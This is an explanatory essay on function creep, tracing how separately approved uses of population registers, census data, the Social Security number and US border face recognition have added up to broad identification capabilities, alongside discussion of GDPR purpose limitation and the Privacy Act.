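# When acceptable narrow uses of a capability add up to a dangerous general one

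## How separately approved uses can add up

A camera at a US airport boarding gate photographs a foreign passenger so that the border agency can confirm who is leaving the country. The agency keeps the photo. Some years later, an immigration officer stops someone on a city street, photographs the person's face with a phone, and searches for a match in the government's stored travel photos to identify them.

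A government can go from identifying people at a gate to identifying strangers on the street without ever deciding to build a system that does the latter. Each step has its own reason, which many people would accept. The same pattern appears with population registers, fraud detection, image scanning, license plate cameras and, most recently, general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. In each case, officials or companies approve uses of a technology one at a time, and the uses together create an ability that nobody approved.

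### Narrow uses, general capabilities and creep

A narrow use is a deployment approved for one stated purpose, such as checking a passenger against a passport photo. A general capability is what the assembled data, equipment or model can do for any purpose, approved or not. Face recognition shows how little can separate the two. One-to-one matching compares a face with one stored photo to confirm a claimed identity. One-to-many matching searches for a face in a collection of photos, called a gallery, to find out who someone is. The Council of the EU's draft law, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), treats these as two distinct functions with different technical processes. That is a sensible legal distinction, but an agency with a few million passport photos and good matching software has most of what it needs for either.

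A tool or skill is dual use if it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A kitchen knife is dual use from the day it is made. Function creep is the gradual change of a system's purpose without a clear decision to change it. A company might install a system to control who enters its grounds, then use the entry records to track attendance, and later use the cameras to check whether workers are wearing face masks.

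The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year complained of function creep, but nobody had written a paper on what it was. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. "Proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, so function creep requires an accepted purpose to depart from. "Transformative" means a change of kind, so twice as many cameras doing the same job would not count. "Imperceptibly" separates creep from ordinary innovation. People object partly to the change and partly to nobody having acknowledged that it needed discussion, according to a longer abstract in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*. Koops places the idea near ratchet effects and slippery slope arguments, and adds that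 a series of steps can look like a straight line even though the final system differs in kind from the original.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, published in the "AI Lexicon" of the AI Now Institute, a New York policy research group, the researcher Arif Kornweitz argues that face recognition and similar systems "are built to be repurposed", so function creep is their normal way of working. On this view, calling each new use an exception falsely implies that the designers once controlled how the system was used. It also hides the political question of who got to decide the system's "proper" purpose.

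Kornweitz's main example is the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, which keeps biometric records of the people it feeds. When the agency announced a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics firm with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would take them for American informants. The agency said Palantir had no access to the personal records. The danger to the workers was real even though no software had changed its function.

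This is a good objection to any review that looks only at what a system is doing today, but it works less well as an account of function creep, because no function had crept in the Syrian case. The workers feared a general capability and the company that might come to hold it. And if all repurposing counts as creep, the term no longer distinguishes the changes that people have reason to complain about. Koops's definition helps someone looking back at a system explain what went wrong with a change, while Kornweitz's argument is useful to someone about to give approval, who ought to expect reuse and count it among the likely results.

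### What an approved use leaves behind

An approved use usually leaves behind data, connections between systems, technical skill, and habit. These remain after the original purpose ends unless someone deliberately removes them.

Reusing data is the most obvious way for separate uses to add up. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, reviewed 321 documented privacy incidents involving AI products. In one, South Korea's Ministry of Justice tried to build a system for screening and identifying travellers using photos of more than 100 million foreigners who had entered through the country's airports. In another, Amazon and Microsoft were accused of improving their products with Diversity in Faces, a set of photos meant for non-commercial research into making face recognition fairer and more accurate across skin colours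 and genders. Journalists curate the database these incidents come from, so we can't use them to estimate how often reuse goes wrong. But they show that a collection gains new value whenever someone invents a new way to search it or learn from it, which may be long after the people in it gave their pictures.

Connecting records matters because it allows inferences about a person that go beyond any single record. Lee and colleagues call this aggregation and found it in 49 of the 321 incidents. Their starkest case of linked sources is a predictive policing platform in Xinjiang, in western China, which drew on street cameras, devices that pick up Wi-Fi signals, health information, banking records and family planning histories. Clinics have good reason to keep family planning records, as banks do to keep ledgers. Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, describes how watching and sorting people began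 in separate spheres, such as the workplace and the police, which digital data have since drawn together. The first link between two agencies tends to be the hardest because it requires a legal agreement, a way to tell that two records belong to the same person (such as a shared identity number), and software to carry the data across. Once these exist, a further exchange may need little more than a request.

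Analysts can apply the skills they developed for one use to another, even after the original records are deleted. In a passage from *Infoglut* reproduced in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015), Mark Andrejevic quotes an analyst named McCue as saying that the techniques for judging credit risk, finding fraud and predicting which customers will change phone company also serve the fight against terrorism. Andrejevic concludes that creep is "all but irresistible". That is too quick, because a method that runs on new data may not work well on it. Terrorism is much rarer than fraud, so the same tool will produce far more false alarms for each true one when it is used to look for terrorists. Still, an organisation that has already hired the analysts and bought the software can try the new use cheaply.

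Habit is the hardest of the four to document. Passengers who have looked into a camera at ten boarding gates may not give much thought to one at a stadium. An agency also gets used to a system once it has a budget line, a trained team and a manager whose job is to find more work for it. It is hard to separate the effect of habit on any later expansion from that of a new emergency or a change of government.

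Even careful reviewers miss most of this when they review one use at a time. Each reviewer's file describes what one system will do for its stated purpose, but seldom what will remain afterwards. The system may do harm only when connected to a second one, which may belong to a different agency or not exist yet. When the second system comes up for review, its reviewer accepts the first as already in place. No file describes the harm because no single applicant proposed it.

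### An invented example with five systems

A made-up example shows how large the error can get. Suppose a town considers five systems, one after another. Each has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2 on its own, and each pair that the town can join adds a further harm of 5.

| System added | Score when reviewed alone | New joins it makes possible | Score counting joins | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
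| First | +8 | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| Second | +8 | 1 | +3 | +11 |
| Third | +8 | 2 | −2 | +9 |
| Fourth | +8 | 3 | −7 | +2 |
| Fifth | +8 | 4 | −12 | −10 |

Five separate reviewers each see a gain of 8 and approve one system, for an expected total gain of 40. But five systems make ten pairs, and at 5 per pair the harm is 50, so the town has a net loss of 10. The *n*th system adds 8 − 5(*n* − 1), because it can join with every system already there, and this is negative from the third system on. A reviewer who counted joins would stop approving systems after the second, when the town's net gain is 11.

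After four systems the town is still slightly better off than when it started. A reviewer who asked only whether the whole programme did more good than harm would therefore find nothing wrong until the fifth, even though the third and fourth had each made things worse. A more careful reviewer who rejected the third system would face an awkward question from its proposer, who would want to know why the town had approved the first when the two are identical.

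The result rests on three assumptions. First, the town can join the systems. If it can't, the total really is +40 and the separate reviews were right. Second, joining them does substantial harm. If the harm were 1 per pair instead of 5, the successive scores would be +8, +7, +6, +5 and +4, and the town should approve all five. Some links even do good. Linking two hospitals' prescription records, for example, might catch dangerous drug combinations, and reviewing systems one at a time would then approve too little. Third, no one reviews all five systems together. An official who did could quickly calculate the combined total.

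These assumptions are worth checking in any real case, because plenty of reuse is harmless or even beneficial. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), from the EU's advisory body of data protection authorities at the time, grants that data already gathered "may also be genuinely useful for other purposes". Kornweitz gives an example of beneficial reuse. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a system that scored American patients' health risks, examining it in a way its makers had not planned for. They found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because it used the cost of past care to estimate how ill people were, and hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients.

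Sometimes a legislature openly debates a new use and votes for it. The system's purpose has then changed, but this is not function creep, because on Koops's definition the problem is that people don't recognize the change as one. Opponents may still be right that the new use is wrong, but they need to argue against that use specifically, since expanding what a system does is not wrong in itself.

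### Rules on use and limits on capability

Someone who wants to prevent harmful accumulation can restrict either the uses of a capability or the capability itself. A use-based rule is a law, policy or contract term that permits or forbids particular uses and leaves the capability in place. For example, the rule "Officers may search travel photos only at the border" leaves both the photos and the search software in place. A capability control limits whether anyone builds a system, what it can do, or who can obtain it. Deleting each photo once the plane has left is a capability control, because it leaves no collection for an officer to search later.

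Rules on use are attractive in the five-system town because, if the council could ban joins and make the ban hold, it could keep all five systems and the whole gain of 40. Limiting the number of systems would leave it with 11, since a capability control often gives up good uses along with bad ones. But the ban might eventually fail through a new law, an emergency or disobedience. If the probability of this is *p* for each pair, the fifth system adds 8 − 20*p* on average, because it brings four possible joins at a harm of 5 each. It is therefore worth having only if *p* is below 0.4, while the third system is worth having if *p* is below 0.8. The more systems a town already has, the more reliable its rules need to be before another is worth adding, though people tend to feel roughly the opposite about a technology they have got used to.

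Some measures fall between the two. The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, whose proposal Kornweitz discusses, would build the permitted purposes into police prediction software, so that it stops when a use looks incompatible and waits for a human to clear it. Kornweitz replies that stopping the system can also hurt people, such as those who need it to run before they can get their documents. The Council of the EU's draft handles one-to-one face matching more neatly, by allowing it where the person keeps "sole control" of the biometric data, for instance because the data are encrypted on a server and only that person holds the key. The organisation running the check could confirm a claimed identity but would lack the technical means to read the stored data for anything else. This adds a capability control to a law that mostly regulates use, but it works only for tasks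 this narrow.

### Purpose limitation and the GDPR's compatibility test

The best-developed use-based rule for personal data is purpose limitation, the legal principle that nobody may collect data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one. Its wording goes back to the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU. As the Article 29 Working Party recounts, a 1973 resolution on private companies' databases barred new uses without "appropriate authorisation". A 1974 resolution on government databases was looser, allowing a new purpose if the law, a competent authority, or an amendment to the database's rules permitted it. Convention 108, a 1981 treaty, introduced the notion of an "incompatible" use, which EU law then adopted.

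It now stands in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Incompatible does not mean different. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) sets out the three routes by which an organisation may lawfully put data to a new purpose: the person consents, an EU or national law provides for it, or the new purpose is compatible with the old one. For the last route, Article 6(4) lists five things to weigh:

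- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, including the relationship between the person and the organisation
- the nature of the data, with special care for sensitive kinds such as health or biometric data
- the possible consequences for the person
- the safeguards, such as encryption

The list is not complete and has no scoring system. The Working Party wanted each case judged individually. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of the guidance on the first factor, the further apart the two purposes are, the harder it is to call them compatible.

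In an invented case, a European airport company photographs passengers' faces at boarding and wants to use the photos in its shops to spot people it has banned for theft. Boarding a plane has little to do with policing a shop. Passengers at a gate expect the photos to be used to let them onto a flight, and few would guess at the other use. Face data that identify people are among the most sensitive kinds of data. A wrong match could lead to a public accusation and a missed flight. Encryption would protect the photos from thieves but would not solve any of these problems. The plan very probably fails. Using the same photos to settle a dispute over whether a passenger had boarded would probably pass.

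The test limits how far a series of small steps can take the data from its original purpose, because it compares each new use with the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. A fifth use, for example, has to be compatible with that purpose, and resembling the fourth use is not enough.

Other features of the test are less helpful. The organisation that wants the new use does the assessment itself, at least until a regulator or a court reviews it. The Working Party also tied context to people's reasonable expectations, and people reasonably expect more reuse once it has become common. The test covers one new purpose at a time, so it can miss some combined effects, as the five reviewers did, though an assessor who took "possible consequences" seriously could ask what else the data might be combined with. Because the test protects personal data, it does little to constrain skills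 or habits. A legislature can also bypass it by passing a law. Police work in the EU falls under a separate directive in any case, and Kornweitz points out that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override purpose limitation in the name of national security.

The rule is also under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The GDPR is already lenient about reusing data for scientific research. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the package would declare such reuse compatible without any Article 6(4) assessment. It also objects that the package would widen the definition of research, so that commercial AI development might qualify. The Council's draft of June 2026 kept the exemption from the assessment but tied it to the GDPR's existing safeguards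 for research.

In October the member states settled their negotiating position. The privacy campaign group noyb raised a different objection to it in *AI*, arguing that companies could treat almost any processing of old personal data "in the context of AI" as a legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's lawful grounds for processing. noyb is campaigning against the text and states the objection in its strongest form. Having a lawful ground is also different from having a compatible purpose. The Working Party held, under the older directive, that an organisation could not make an incompatible use acceptable merely by finding a new ground for it. Whether that would still hold for AI training may well have to be decided in court. The text was not yet law when the Council agreed its position. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that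 negotiations between the institutions could start only once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

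## Population registers, identity numbers and the first privacy laws

Lawmakers began writing purpose limitation into law in the 1970s. By then governments had kept central records on whole populations for decades, and officials had used some of those records in ways their designers never planned.

### The Dutch population register

A population register is a continuously updated record of a country's residents and their addresses. The Dutch government finished a very thorough one shortly before the Second World War. H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistics bureau, wrote in 1938 that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify the work of town halls and help social research, as the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson recount in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001).

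Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940, and in January 1941 its commissioner there, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. According to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006), officials recorded each person on a special form, copied the details onto the person's card in the population register, and sent the form to the national registration office in The Hague. J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor there, had the forms made into a card index of Jews, and one copy went to the German agency that chose people for deportation. This took months, so the German security police also made town halls draw up their own lists. Hardly anyone is known to have refused to register. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jewish.

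Officials also stamped a "J" on Jews' identity cards, so any policeman could identify them by asking for papers. The Germans deported 107,000 Jews and murdered about 102,000 of them, according to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history education site.

The information about grandparents was new, but the peacetime register gave the occupiers cards and addresses for the whole population, and an office that knew how to keep such records. They also kept the staff. *General Introduction Part II*, from the Holocaust research network EHRI, explains that the Germans left daily administration in western Europe to local civil servants wherever they could. Seltzer and Anderson think professional zeal and career opportunity motivated Lentz more than ideology did.

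About 73 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands died, against 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. The historian Johan Blom attributes much of the difference to the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its nearly complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Croes reviews several other explanations that Blom and others have offered. Nazi civilians governed the Netherlands, and the SS strongly influenced their administration, whereas the German army ran Belgium and France and was less willing to help. The Netherlands had no large forests to hide in, and its land borders led only to Germany and occupied Belgium. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller add that deportations ran more smoothly in the Netherlands, through deception as well as threats. Early violence in Belgium frightened Jews into hiding, while organized Dutch resistance got going only around May 1943, when most of the victims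 were already dead.

Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes tested some of these ideas inside the Netherlands by matching the town halls' lists against a book listing the dead. They could do this for 306 municipalities. Among towns with at least a hundred Jewish inhabitants, survival ranged from 12 percent in Winschoten to 68 percent in Blaricum. Officials registered Jews the same way everywhere, so registration can't explain these differences, and Croes rejects the idea that Jews were doomed once they registered. Towns with more pro-German policemen had fewer survivors. Croes also points to the hunt for people in hiding, in which police and bounty hunters caught at least 12,000 Jews, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium.

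His evidence shows that registration was not enough to determine who died. It doesn't show that registration made little difference, since a system that was the same in every Dutch town may still help explain why a smaller share of Jews survived in the Netherlands than in Belgium. The hunt for hidden Jews also explains less of that gap than it first seems to. About 46,000 more people would have had to survive in the Netherlands to match the Belgian rate, and the known difference in arrests is only a few thousand. More of the gap probably comes from how many Jews went into hiding. Croes cautiously estimates that 28,000 of 140,000 did in the Netherlands, while at least 25,000 of 66,000 did in Belgium. Registration may have mattered here too, because people in hiding often needed false papers and Dutch papers were hard to fake.

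Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, asks whether registration was an essential step in the persecution or a useful aid. The figures for Dutch towns fit "useful aid" better, which is still a serious criticism of a system built to save clerks time.

### The 1940 census and Japanese Americans

In the United States, officials used a census against part of the population without any change of regime. The census had a confidentiality rule that was stronger than earlier protections. President Taft had promised in a 1910 proclamation that nobody could be harmed by answering. During the First World War, officials used the answers to find men who had not registered for the draft, arguing that a presidential proclamation lacked the force of law. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) traces how Congress closed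 this gap in 1929 with a law that allowed only statistical uses of the answers, let only sworn census employees see individual forms, and barred any use to a person's detriment.

The rule held at first. In 1939, after the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused FBI requests, the Justice Department drafted a bill to open individual census records to the FBI and military intelligence. The bureau's director, William Lane Austin, opposed the bill and the administration dropped it. In early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion* uses government archives to show that his successor, J. C. Capt, began work on a similar bill within days. That bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, Capt sought an executive order to get around the law but didn't get one. In February 1942 he had the change added to a large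 emergency bill, which became the Second War Powers Act in late March.

Section 1402 of that Act let the Secretary of Commerce, who oversaw the bureau, give any of its records to any government agency whose head asked in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". The section covered records the department held "now or hereafter", which included the answers people had given in 1940 under the old promise.

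But the bureau had begun helping the army before the law changed. Two days after Pearl Harbor it published the first of a series of reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave counts for small districts to the military. The next month it sent Calvert Dedrick, a senior statistician, to San Francisco to help with the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and it supplied maps showing how many lived on each city block. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", meaning totals for areas so small that soldiers or police can act on them. The confidentiality law protected microdata, which are records of individuals. The block maps named nobody, but an officer could still use them to see which streets to search.

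Historians argued for decades over whether the bureau had also handed over names. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson produced documents showing that it had. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked in August 1943 for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Secret Service cited a threat against President Roosevelt, although the man had made the remark 17 months earlier and was in hospital with schizophrenia. The bureau supplied the list within seven days, which was legal under Section 1402. The list covered 79 people, according to the news site HeraldNet, and the researchers found no record of similar lists for other places.

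Seltzer took the speed of the reply to Morgenthau as a sign that this was "a well-established path". It may have been, but perhaps mainly for data on businesses. Anderson and Seltzer counted 31 requests under Section 1402 in the 96 days after the rules came into force, all from three agencies concerned with production, prices and trade. Frequent requests for business data would also explain the quick reply. Section 1402 lapsed in 1947, and the 1929 protections applied again.

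The bureau was slow to admit any of this. Okamura, in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, told the federal commission on the wartime internment that from the 1960 census on, the bureau had claimed in its publicity to have refused to give the War Department the names of Japanese Americans in 1942. In 2000 its director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologized for its part in the removal. At the time, the bureau acknowledged giving out neighbourhood figures but denied releasing names. Prewitt writes in *Statistics in the National Interest* that he apologized to protect the response rate in that year's census. After the 2007 discovery, when he had left the bureau, he accepted that it had released individual records, which he called "much more serious", and wrote that he would have worded the apology differently. A serving official told Scientific American that the law is very different today and that staff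 review everything the bureau releases.

The block maps raise the harder question of whether a statistical agency should release figures that could harm a group. It came up again after the attacks of September 2001, when the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security local figures on people of Arab ancestry. Prewitt argues that an agency can't refuse to publish figures on those grounds, since nearly every policy based on statistics helps some groups at others' expense. He would still have refused this request, because it would make people less willing to answer the census. Anderson and Seltzer reply that sharing out costs and benefits differs from locating a racial group for the security services, and they want agencies to treat small-area figures as a separate risk. Their test is better for this purpose, because Prewitt's depends on the public finding out, and people couldn't have reacted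 to a list that stayed secret for 64 years.

### From account number to general identifier

The Social Security number began in 1936 with one narrow use, which was to record each worker's earnings so that the government could calculate a pension. Names were unsuitable because too many people shared them. Officials considered fingerprints, but the public associated those with criminals. The Census Bureau declined to register workers, partly because it had promised to use its information only for statistics. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history from the Social Security Administration, describes a pledge that only staff who needed workers' applications for their jobs would see them. The pledge became the agency's first regulation in 1937.

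The number started to spread almost at once.

| Date | Decision | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Within months of the launch | The agency gives a number to anyone who applies | State unemployment offices were using the numbers, and some employers preferred workers who had one |
| 1943 | President Roosevelt tells federal agencies to use it for any new system of permanent account numbers | To avoid the cost of separate systems |
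| 1961 | The Civil Service Commission adopts it | To identify federal employees |
| 1962 | The tax service adopts it | Tax reporting |
| 1966 | The Veterans Administration adopts it | Hospital admissions and patient records |
| 1970 | Congress makes banks and securities dealers collect it | To identify all their customers |
| 1976 | Congress lets states require it | Taxes, state benefits, driver's licenses and vehicle registration |
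| 1986 | Congress requires it for dependents over the age of five | Tax returns |

*Executive Order 9397* (Roosevelt, 1943) gives the fullest argument of any of these steps. Some seventy million people already had a number, and a single system would serve "economy and orderly administration", according to the text kept by the Social Security Administration. Roosevelt also told agencies to keep the information confidential. Most were slow to adopt the number until computers arrived in the 1960s. After that, nearly every new use was justified in the same way. Almost everyone already had a number, so using it was cheaper than inventing another, and each adoption strengthened the case for the next.

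Together, these uses made records easy to join. If ten agencies each number people in their own way, linking all their files means working out 45 sets of matches, one for each pair of agencies. If they all use the same number for each person, they can skip that work.

In 1971 a task force inside the Social Security Administration advised the agency to do nothing to promote the Social Security number as an identifier. In 1973 its parent department concluded that the country should not have a national identifier and that this number would make a poor one. Congress later required the number for food stamps, student loans and much else, and federal law put almost no limit on businesses asking for it. A 2008 order made its use optional in new federal systems, 65 years after Roosevelt's order had required it.

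The number also became useful to identity thieves, because organisations treated knowing it as proof of identity, although the card was never meant to prove identity. In 1938 a wallet maker put a sample card bearing a secretary's real number in its wallets, and 5,755 people were using that number as their own by 1943.

Most of these steps were public, and Congress voted for many of them. Individually, they are not function creep as Koops defines it. But no one ever held a vote on whether to have a national identifier, and the official reports that addressed the question recommended against one.

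### The Privacy Act of 1974

By the early 1970s many Americans feared that the government would gather its scattered files in one place. A 1965 proposal for a National Data Center, a central store of federal data, had helped start a decade of argument about this. Watergate and the FBI's secret COINTELPRO campaign against people it thought subversive then showed what officials might do with such files. Congress responded with the Privacy Act of 1974. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sets out the Act's main provisions in its *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit against the government. It is one side's argument, but it quotes the statute closely.

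The Act applies to a "system of records", which means a group of records from which a federal agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier, such as a photograph or fingerprint. A box of letters that clerks search only by date therefore falls outside the definition, even if every letter is signed.

An agency may keep information about a person only if it is "relevant and necessary" to a purpose that a statute or a presidential order requires the agency to carry out. This rule is partly a capability control, but a president can add a new purpose by order, which may allow the agency to keep information it previously could not.

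The agency must also publish a system of records notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice states whom the system covers, what kinds of record it holds, and how the agency stores and disposes of them. It also lists each "routine use", including who will receive the records and why. A routine use is a disclosure outside the agency for a purpose compatible with the reason the agency collected the record. The Act lets an agency make such disclosures without asking the person concerned.

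An agency can widen a system's purpose by its own decision if it adds a new routine use. Suppose a department that runs veterans' hospitals wants to send patients' addresses to another department that collects unpaid debts. It holds the addresses lawfully because it needs them to treat people. It publishes a revised notice that lists debt collection as a routine use and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. After considering the comments, it can go ahead without a vote in Congress. The main legal obstacle is that the new use must be "compatible" with the purpose for which the addresses were collected, and debt collection is very different from medical care. But the department first makes that judgement itself, and an objector may have to go to court to overturn it. Agencies that match their records with one another today rely on such notices.

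The notice does solve one of the problems in Koops's definition, because a change that an agency has published in advance is no longer imperceptible, at least to the few people who read the Federal Register. But the notice does much less to stop the change, and a system could move as far from its origins through a long series of properly published notices as it would through secret decisions.

The Act is stricter about political activity. An agency may not keep records of how anyone exercises First Amendment rights, such as free speech, unless an exception applies. The most important exception covers records "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". A police agency can describe much of its work in those terms. EPIC filed its complaint in the suit over records of people who watched immigration raids.

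### A change of ruler and a change of law

The Dutch register became dangerous because the country's rulers changed, and the census became dangerous because the law governing it changed. Rules on how a register may be used offer little protection against a new ruler, who can order officials to ignore them. In the 1930s, Rwanda's Belgian colonial administration used a population register to fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi. The register outlasted Belgian rule and several changes of power, and the organizers of the 1994 genocide used it to plan killings, according to Seltzer and Anderson.

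A rule can be repealed, but it can at least delay the uses it forbids. The census rule withstood the Justice Department in 1939 and then Capt's first attempts to repeal it. Congress repealed it less than four months after Pearl Harbor, so it lasted until the first serious emergency. Repeal also required a new director who wanted it, and a law can do little to ensure that the next director will defend the rule as Austin did.

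After the war the Dutch government chose a capability control. It removed religion from both the census and the population register, and told town halls to send in the cards marked "J" for destruction. Even this was incomplete, because many towns had kept copies of the lists they made for the Germans. Croes and Tammes were able to count the survivors using those copies.

Leaving information out can make discrimination harder to prove, which is why some minority groups in the United States and Britain have been among the strongest supporters of detailed questions on race and ethnicity. Statisticians can reduce the danger of collecting such information by questioning a sample of people instead of everyone, or by swapping some answers between records in a way that keeps the totals roughly right. The organizers of one sensitive survey kept answers and names in separate files and stored the file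 linking them in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not reach it. These methods suit statistics, which don't require knowing who gave which answer, but they are little help with a pension account or a population register, because the government has to be able to find the person.

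## Airport face matching and identification on the street

The Social Security number helped agencies join their files on a person whose number they knew. A face can serve the same purpose even if the person tells the government nothing, because an officer can photograph it from a few feet away. The United States began matching travellers' faces to fix a gap in its border records. Less than ten years after the first trials, immigration agents were using travel photos to identify strangers in American cities.

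### From departure records to a gallery of travellers

In 1996 Congress ordered the immigration service to build an automated system that would record each foreigner's arrival and departure and match the two. The system was meant to find people who had outstayed their visas, which was hard to do with the paper departure cards that airlines collected. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, required officials to focus on biometrics, which are measurements of the body such as fingerprints or faces.

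US officials began taking fingerprints and photos from arriving visitors in 2004. Checking people as they left was harder, because American airports have no passport control on the way out and fingerprinting several hundred people at a gate would delay the flight. Face matching was more practical, since the government already held a photo of almost everyone on an international flight and a camera could check each passenger in seconds. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) tried face matching in Atlanta in 2016 and developed it into the Traveler Verification Service.

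In November 2018 CBP published a privacy assessment of the service, which is a document explaining what a system does with personal data. The service works in four steps:

1. The airline sends CBP its passenger list, as the law already required.
2. CBP gathers passport, visa and earlier border photos of the people on the list into a gallery for that flight.
3. A camera at the gate photographs each passenger, and software searches the gallery for the same face.
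4. If the software finds a match, the passenger boards and CBP records the departure. If not, someone checks the passport by hand.

CBP confirms who is boarding by running a one-to-many search of a very small gallery. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers before they reach the gates, uses one-to-one matching against the photo on the traveller's ID, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. A machine that only does one-to-one matching can't name a stranger, because it has no gallery to search. CBP's software can name anyone whose photo is in the gallery, so its use stayed narrow mainly because CBP limited the gallery to a single flight's passengers.

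CBP deletes the new photos of US citizens within 12 hours. It sends those of most foreigners to the central biometric store of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which can keep them for 75 years. Deleting citizens' photos stops the gate cameras from building up a collection of recent pictures, but the government still has the passport photos that went into the gallery, and a passport photo is enough to identify someone on the street.

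Until 2025, CBP's regulations limited departure checks to pilot programmes at a small number of airports and seaports, and exempted children under 14 and people over 79. A rule published in October 2025 removed both limits. Since late December 2025, CBP has been allowed to photograph any noncitizen entering or leaving by air, land or sea, while citizens may still ask for a manual check. By then CBP was matching faces on arrival at all US international airports, and it expected to cover departures from all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years.

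Few of these steps look strange on their own. A country that issues temporary visas has a reason to track who has left, and checking a face is quicker than taking fingerprints. Congress also asked for the system several times. The larger change came when agents began searching the photos away from the border.

### The Automated Targeting System

CBP already had another system, the Automated Targeting System, that could connect a traveller's photo with many other records. It began as a way to decide which travellers and cargo to inspect more closely. EPIC, whose lawsuit quotes DHS's privacy documents at length, describes it as both a database and a tool for searching other databases. It takes in records from more than a dozen federal systems and draws on commercial data brokers, who supply license plate sightings and other data.

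An officer can upload a photo and run what DHS calls a "Super Query", which searches many databases at once. Officers can therefore look someone up by face, as they would by name or Social Security number. They can also create "lookout" records on people they find suspicious, and collect photos from such records into galleries. Uploaded photos stay in the system and can turn up in later searches, so the collection grows as officers use it.

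DHS normally keeps the system's records for 15 years. It can keep intelligence from investigations for 30 years and records on people matched to a watchlist for 75.

DHS last revised the system's Privacy Act notice in 2012. The notice describes a tool for assessing the risks of international travellers and shipments, and it mostly covers people such as passengers, crew and importers. DHS described the face search in a December 2019 update to a privacy assessment. EPIC argues that the notice doesn't cover records about people who merely watch or film immigration agents. DHS has some basis for disagreeing, because the last purpose listed in the notice is helping to enforce any law the department administers, which includes much more than airport enforcement.

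### Mobile Fortify

In 2025, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. CBP agents use it too. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes how an agent points the phone at someone's face and the app returns biographical details and whether the person has been ordered to leave the country. Cox's news site, 404 Media, first disclosed the app in June 2025. Its early reports, based on internal documents, said that the app sent faces to the Traveler Verification Service and to a Border Patrol system holding records of arrests and seizures, and that it could also search more widely across other federal and state databases.

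The Traveler Verification Service could therefore identify people on the street using much the same software. There it searched for a face among photos of a large part of the travelling public, rather than only those of the passengers on one flight, as it did at the gate.

Reports vary on how many photos the app can search. 404 Media's early coverage gave 200 million, and a later, often repeated figure is 1.2 billion. The two figures probably measure different things, though both are counts of images rather than people. The smaller is the number of photos prepared for the app to search, while the larger is closer to the total number of face images in DHS's central store, which holds several pictures of anyone who crosses the border often.

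DHS keeps photos taken with the app on the street for 15 years, including those of US citizens, but it keeps a citizen's photo from an airport boarding gate for only 12 hours. Its documents say that people can't decline to be scanned with the app.

By January 2026 agents had used face recognition in the field more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago that EPIC quotes. This count may include the same person more than once. Cox reports that the app has made mistakes, including misidentifying one woman twice.

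One can reasonably argue that none of this departs from the original purpose and that the app only makes an old task faster. Congress wanted entry and exit records to find people who had overstayed, and those people are by definition still in the country. Immigration officers also had the power to question people about their status long before the app existed.

The argument works best for someone agents already have grounds to suspect. It is weaker for a passer-by, because an agent who doesn't know whether a stranger is a citizen has to run a face search to find out. A system for checking on foreign visitors then becomes one for identifying everyone. This change is much closer to function creep, as Koops defines it, than the spread of the Social Security number was. Congress voted for the entry-exit system and CBP published rules for the gates, but the public learned of the street searches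 from leaked documents.

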